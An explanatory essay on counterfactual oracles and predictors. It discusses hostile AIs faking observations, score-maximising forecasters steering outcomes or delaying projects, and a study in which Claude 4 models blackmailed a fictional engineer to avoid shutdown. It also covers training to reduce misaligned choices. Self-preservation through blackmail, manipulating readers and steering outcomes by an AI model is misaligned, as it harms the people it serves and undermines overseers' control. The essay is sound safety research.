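The table uses invented values of c, with b at 0.1%.

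| What the user tells the model to assume | Probability without a hostile AI | Probability that a hostile AI faked it |
|---|---|---|
| A severe chip shortage | 10% | 1% |
| A nuclear war that destroys the chip industry | 1% | 9% |
| The war, then a research breakthrough | 0.1% | 50% |
| A complete solution to AI safety, published tomorrow | 0.01% | 91% |

Someone trying to avoid a 5% chance of a hostile AI arising over the next decade would make matters worse by assuming the war. The figures would improve if the AI didn't know which observations users would choose, since it would then be less likely to fake the right ones.

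Hubinger and colleagues also consider training a model only on older data, from when a hostile AI was much less likely to exist. If b is one in a million, the war scenario has only about a 0.01% chance of being fake. But the model would have less training data and no information about recent events. Users could also split a project into many short, separate predictions. If hostile AI were equally likely to arise in every month, 120 one-month predictions would carry the same total risk as one ten-year prediction. The benefit comes from avoiding later years, when hostile AI is more likely. But users can't feed one prediction into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious.

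Their simplest advice is to make less ambitious requests. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a request for research better than people could produce is a request for an AI's work. Users could try increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit.

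A counterfactual oracle can use only some of these methods, because its judge needs a real outcome and people can't start a war after an erasure to produce one. It can still be limited to short periods and modest questions. It has one advantage, which Hubinger and colleagues also recognise, in that a hostile AI can't influence a truly random draw, so assuming that the draw hid the answer doesn't make such an AI more likely. Telling a model about the draw is less effective, because the model may predict that someone tampered with the generator. An oracle that has learned from real erasures is less likely to do so. But Hubinger and colleagues doubt that ignoring a model's output is a complete solution, since other powerful predictors could still affect the world it describes. They think the predicted world probably needs to contain no powerful AI at all.

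More recent proposals would let users specify facts as well as observations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no persistent goals. It estimates the probability of a statement given certain conditions, including counterfactual ones, and can predict things nobody has observed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea and defines an honest predictor as one whose outputs depend only on its prior beliefs, its class of models and its data, and not on the consequences of its answers.

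Such a predictor wouldn't accept the reward that Armstrong's hostile AI offers. It could still reproduce a hostile message if somebody asked what text will appear next year, because that may be the honest answer. A user could avoid the problem of faked observations by instead asking how likely a research method is to work given that no hostile AI exists. This works only if the predictor has learned what that condition means, and not just what the world looks like when nobody has noticed a hostile AI.

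### Reading only a summary

Gurkenglas proposed accepting that some predicted messages will be hostile and limiting how much they can affect what people read. A program draws 100 messages from the oracle's distribution, of which perhaps ten are hostile, and people see only the answer to a question about the whole set. The program adds random noise to this answer using *differential privacy*, a technique that hospitals could use to publish statistics without revealing any patient's record. Changing one message can then change the probability of any possible answer by at most a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.01, ten hostile messages can change that probability by about 10% at most. Gurkenglas also suggested a looser limit, under which all the hostile messages together could at most double the probability, and described this as giving the hostile AIs one bit of influence.

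Even that limit makes the answer much less precise. Suppose researchers ask how many of the 100 messages report that a certain experiment worked. To keep ten hostile messages within the limit, the program must add noise with an average size of about 14 messages. The published count will usually show a majority reporting success if 80 messages do, but often won't if only 55 do. Drawing more messages doesn't help, because the number of hostile ones, and therefore the noise, grows in proportion. The noise becomes a smaller share of the total only if the hostile share falls. If one message in 100 is hostile, the noise averages about 1.4 messages in 100.

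Wei Dai objected that the method seemed to rule out many of the most useful questions, including all of Wei Dai's contest entries. Gurkenglas agreed that it would completely scramble the messages for anyone trying to read them, but suggested a use that might still work. People could ask for future share prices and have a program look for a trading strategy that makes money even if some of the forecasts are fake. The drawback, Gurkenglas added, was that the trader who assumed the lowest chance of hostile AI would win the market.

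## Whether language models are already counterfactual predictors

In pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of existing text. Rubi and Johannes count such models as a kind of oracle. People wrote most of that text before the model predicted anything, so its predictions could not have changed the words they were scored against. Pretraining therefore resembles a long run of erased episodes, except that nobody had to hide the answers. But this resemblance is only weak evidence that a pretrained model will behave like a counterfactual oracle once people read its answers.

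### Labels written in advance

Let the corpus be the words w₁, w₂, …, w_T, and let q(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}) be the probability that the model gives to the word that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to raise

R = Σ log q(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over every word in the corpus. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by reporting its true probability for each word. It cannot raise its score by changing the words, because they are already written. In the counterfactual oracle's reward, I_E · S(F, o), this amounts to setting I_E to 1 in every training episode. Labels are also plentiful, since a corpus supplies one for every word.

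During pretraining, one prediction also cannot make the next one easier, because the model always sees the real preceding words, whatever it predicted. When the model writes an answer, it sees its own words instead, and it could make the rest of the answer easier to predict by starting to repeat itself. Pretraining neither rewards nor penalises a tendency to do this, because the opportunity never arises.

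### Dates in place of a draw

Pretraining has the supervision and independent labels listed as features in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, but lacks the random selection and continual learning.

A random draw decides which of a counterfactual oracle's answers are scored. Pretraining instead scores a model's predictions of text from before the cutoff, and not its answers to users after release. A model can easily tell a user's question from an old web page. Pretraining would therefore never penalise a model that predicts every page of its corpus honestly but threatens some of its users, whereas random erasure would send a few of the threats to the judge.

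Without random erasure, developers must either freeze a model and let its knowledge go out of date or train it on newer text, which describes a world where people have been reading its answers.

### Three ways to treat a reader

A corpus in which no prediction affected its own outcome cannot determine how a model will account for its readers' reactions, as Rubi and Johannes argued about historical data. Suppose a newspaper asks a language model for the chance of a run on the bank described earlier. Depositors' reactions would make a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate, but if nobody publishes a forecast, the chance is 55%.

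A model might answer as if nobody will read its forecast, and give 55%. It might instead predict what will really happen, including the depositors' reaction. This leads it towards a fixed point or, if it maximises its score, towards falsely announcing that a run is certain. Or it might fail to account for its own influence, because it has the information that the newspaper will print some AI system's forecast but doesn't identify that system as itself. If it predicts that the printed forecast will be 20%, it calculates how depositors would react to that figure and answers 16%.

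| How the model treats its readers | Forecast | Real chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as if unread | 55% | 54% |
| Blind to its own effect, expects 20% in print | 16% | 13% |
| Honest about the effect of its forecast | 10%, 60% or 90% | Same as the forecast |
| Maximises its score, aware of the effect | 100% | 95% |

All four models would have the same record on past banks, since no AI forecast was in print.

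Rubi and Johannes think the safest model is one that ignores every consequence of its predictions, and that a counterfactual predictor is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it does the same. A model could describe an imaginary world and still choose its words for their effect on the real one, much as someone might argue about whether Harry Potter could beat Superman in order to impress friends. A model that ignores consequences may still end up at a fixed point, because if it models the newspaper's AI very accurately, it is modelling a copy of itself that models another copy. But nothing has selected that fixed point to serve a goal. The most dangerous model is one that predicts the real world and takes its own influence into account, because it could steer toward worlds that are easy to predict, and those may be terrible.

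They think the ideal blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that makes it more likely. Their case against the score-maximiser is somewhat more encouraging. A model has to estimate the probabilities first, and in training it scores best by simply reporting them. It doesn't need to calculate which report would score best after publication, so a simpler model would leave that step out. That model would not favour either of two forecasts that would both come true.

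Readers also rule out some of the worst fixed points. Someone who reads a forecast that an investment will ruin them won't invest, so the forecast turns out wrong. This protection disappears when each reader gains by joining in, as depositors do in a bank run.

Another difference doesn't show during pretraining, because the order of the corpus is fixed. A model with the objective of maximizing total accuracy over its lifetime would do best with many easy questions, and one with the objective of minimizing total error would do best with hardly any questions. After release, either model could give up some accuracy to change what people ask.

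### Corpora that contain earlier models' work

The assumption that people wrote the labels before any model made predictions becomes less accurate each year. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers used programs to detect AI-written text and corrected for detection errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the latest snapshot contained text that an AI system had written or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It is 11.6% on the most prominent sites and 27.5% on the least prominent.

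This figure is a share of web pages. The share of words in a training corpus may be quite different, because developers filter what they collect. The figure also includes pages that an AI system only edited. It is therefore a poor measure of how much the labels depend on earlier predictions, but it shows that developers can no longer assume the labels are independent.

An AI-written page teaches the next model to imitate an earlier one. Earlier forecasts can also affect the labels on pages that people wrote. If investors acted on a model's forecast, a journalist's report of the company's profit includes the effect of their trades. Take the fictional company that makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if investors read a forecast of o. Suppose a share s of the records in each new corpus comes from cases where investors read the previous model's forecast. If each model learns the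 average recorded profit, the forecasts settle at

(6 − 1.8s) / (1 − 0.6s).

With s at 25%, this is about 6.5, and with s at 50% it is about 7.3. It reaches the full fixed point of 10.5 only when investors have read every forecast. The unread records steady the bank forecast in a similar way. If more than about a fifth of the records are unread, retraining leads to the same forecast wherever it starts, so a panic can't sustain itself through training alone. With three-quarters of the records unread, the forecast stays at about 55%.

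These calculations assume that the model can't distinguish the two kinds of record. A language model often can, because reports mention dates and published forecasts. It could learn one pattern for banks with a published forecast and another for banks without one, then apply the first to its own forecasts. Its training data would contain examples of predictions changing outcomes, which Rubi and Johannes assumed were missing, and a model that took its readers into account would fit those examples better.

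Developers could make this worse by comparing models on fresh web pages. A model whose output fills the web will predict the web more easily, so the comparison would reward influence over the web. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rules this out by letting developers choose between versions only on fixed data.

### Rewards for answers that somebody reads

Pretraining is usually only the first stage. Developers often go on to have people judge the model's answers and then train it to produce the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If V(o) is the judge's rating of answer o, the reward is

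R = (1 − I_E) · V(o).

Training on human feedback depends entirely on answers that somebody has read, which is the reverse of the counterfactual design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* identifies this training as a source of unintended goals, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them.

Reinforcement learning has this defect only when the model's answer can affect whatever determines the reward. If a program checks a proof, there is no reader to persuade, and if the model forecasts an event that has already happened, its answer cannot change the event.

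A model with tools can also act to make its forecasts come true. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a predictor that aims for the best expected score when it answers from one that aims for its answer to look right in hindsight. The two behave identically on past data, where neither can act after answering. But if a model forecasts that a software project will miss its deadline and later gets access to the project's code, only the second kind of predictor has a reason to delay the project.

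A language model can also manipulate people without any reward for doing so, because it has learned to imitate authors who do. If it accurately predicts how a salesman would finish a letter, the letter will be persuasive. One commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post similarly argued that a network imitating someone who plans far ahead is unlikely to be short-sighted itself, and that the imitation is often useful because it looks ahead.

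### Predictions about AI that models read

The corpus also includes writing about AI systems, which often portrays them as liars or rebels. A model that has learned to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant might behave that way when its developers tell it that it is one. The writing would then be a self-fulfilling prediction, made true by a model trained on it.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion word pieces. They left one corpus unchanged and removed most discussion of AI from another by replacing about 9% of its documents. They also added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to two more copies of the ordinary corpus. AI systems facing difficult choices behaved badly in the documents added to one copy and well in those added to the other. The researchers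 described situations to each model and asked it to pick one of two actions, one of which was deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not others.

| Text in the corpus | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
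| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and only their effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered. After further training on conversations and human preferences, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, so the idea that bad fiction produces bad AI did not hold after the later training. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real job.

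Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in a commercial model. In tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the principles documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned its original expectations from science fiction. Their experiments show that good stories help, but are weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from.

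The timing of such training may matter, but the results conflict. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents in a corpus. In each comment, an imagined assistant judged the preceding text by a written set of values. Models that saw the comments from the start of pretraining made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, while models that saw them only at the end did not. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for models with 3 billion parameters trained on five times as much text. But Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding their documents in the last tenth of training. Their documents closely resembled many of their test questions, which may be why adding them late was enough.

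These tests measured choices in dilemmas, not forecasts. They are still relevant to the three ways of treating a reader, because something other than the training score must determine which one a model adopts. Text about how AI predictors behave could be one influence. Developers could test this by giving a model descriptions of forecasters that report their probabilities and ignore the consequences, then checking whether its published forecasts change.

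Removing the subject altogether is unlikely to produce a blind model. Rubi and Johannes note that a model might infer its own situation from something as simple as the fact that prediction machines exist.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

A language model can also learn to forecast directly. Developers collect questions that have already resolved, give the model only information from before each outcome, and score its probabilities. The outcomes predate the forecasts, so the model cannot have influenced them. The developers have to use events from after the model's training data ends, or it may remember the answers. Suppose it gives a 30% probability to events that happen 30% of the time. If it remembers one outcome in ten, its average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.19, and it looks better at forecasting than it is.

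A good record on such questions shows how accurate the model is when nobody reads its forecasts, and its accuracy may differ when people do. The outcomes may also reflect somebody else's forecast, since people could read a public forecasting site's probabilities before its questions resolved. If investors had always seen a crowd forecast of 10.5 for the fictional company, and it then made 10.5, a model trained on those records would learn the fixed point without ever publishing a forecast, just as one firm's oracle can learn from the effects of another's.

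Rubi and Johannes give two small real examples from prediction markets, where people bet on whether a particular person would find a research partner or a romantic one. A high probability makes the person seem desirable, and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either could affect who gets in touch. If a trusted language model supplied the probability, several answers could each turn out to be accurate, and training on past questions wouldn't have taught the model which one to give.

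The operators could measure this effect by withholding some forecasts at random. If they also trained the forecaster only on the withheld questions, it would become a counterfactual oracle. Suppose that, among questions where the model forecasts 80%, the event happens 80% of the time if people see the forecast and 70% if they don't. With about 150 shown and 150 withheld forecasts, the gap would be twice its standard error.

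### Predicting without a stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal of 2025, described earlier, would keep the fixed data of pretraining and drop the rewards for pleasing readers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the more formal version from 2026, also changes the form of the data. When someone makes a claim in writing, the new dataset records who wrote it and when, and treats whether it is true as a separate question. A user can then ask whether a product works, rather than what a salesman would write about it. The full design would not begin with an existing language model, because the data has to separate what people wrote from what is true from the start.

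The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset, and training must not reward or select it for the consequences of its answers. If developers later observe those consequences, they may add them to the next predictor's dataset as ordinary observations. This could bring back the drift between generations, so to prevent that, the predictor must also learn to treat publishing a forecast as an action with effects. In the company example, it would learn how profit depends on the published figure and keep those cases separate from the ones where the forecast went unread. The proposal suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes, so that the dataset contains examples of such effects.

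The predictor itself doesn't decide what to publish. A separate program looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, the published forecast is q),

where Q(y | x, …) is the predictor's probability for y, given x and the publication. For the bank, the solutions are 10%, 60% and 90%, and the program would choose among them by a written rule that people can inspect. If there is no solution, it publishes a forecast with a small gap between the two sides. In the Covid example, where a forecast above one half leads to distancing and few cases, the smallest gap is fifty points, at a forecast of 50%. The program can also refuse to publish if the predictor estimates that doing so would cause too much harm.

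The safety argument bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. The probability is at most C · R. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because the proposal gives reasons to expect C and R to be small but doesn't measure them. The case for a small C assumes that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, so it doesn't extend to a language model that has learned from human ratings. The argument also covers only one predictor at a time and doesn't address what happens when several interact.

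Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this system would be accurate about the world its readers live in and would not have to hide any answers. But somebody has to write the rule for choosing between accurate forecasts. Rubi and Johannes object to that step in general, because people hoped that building an oracle would let them avoid problems like picking the better future for humanity. For the bank, almost everyone would choose the 10% forecast. In an election where either candidate would win if the forecast named them, no rule for choosing would be neutral.
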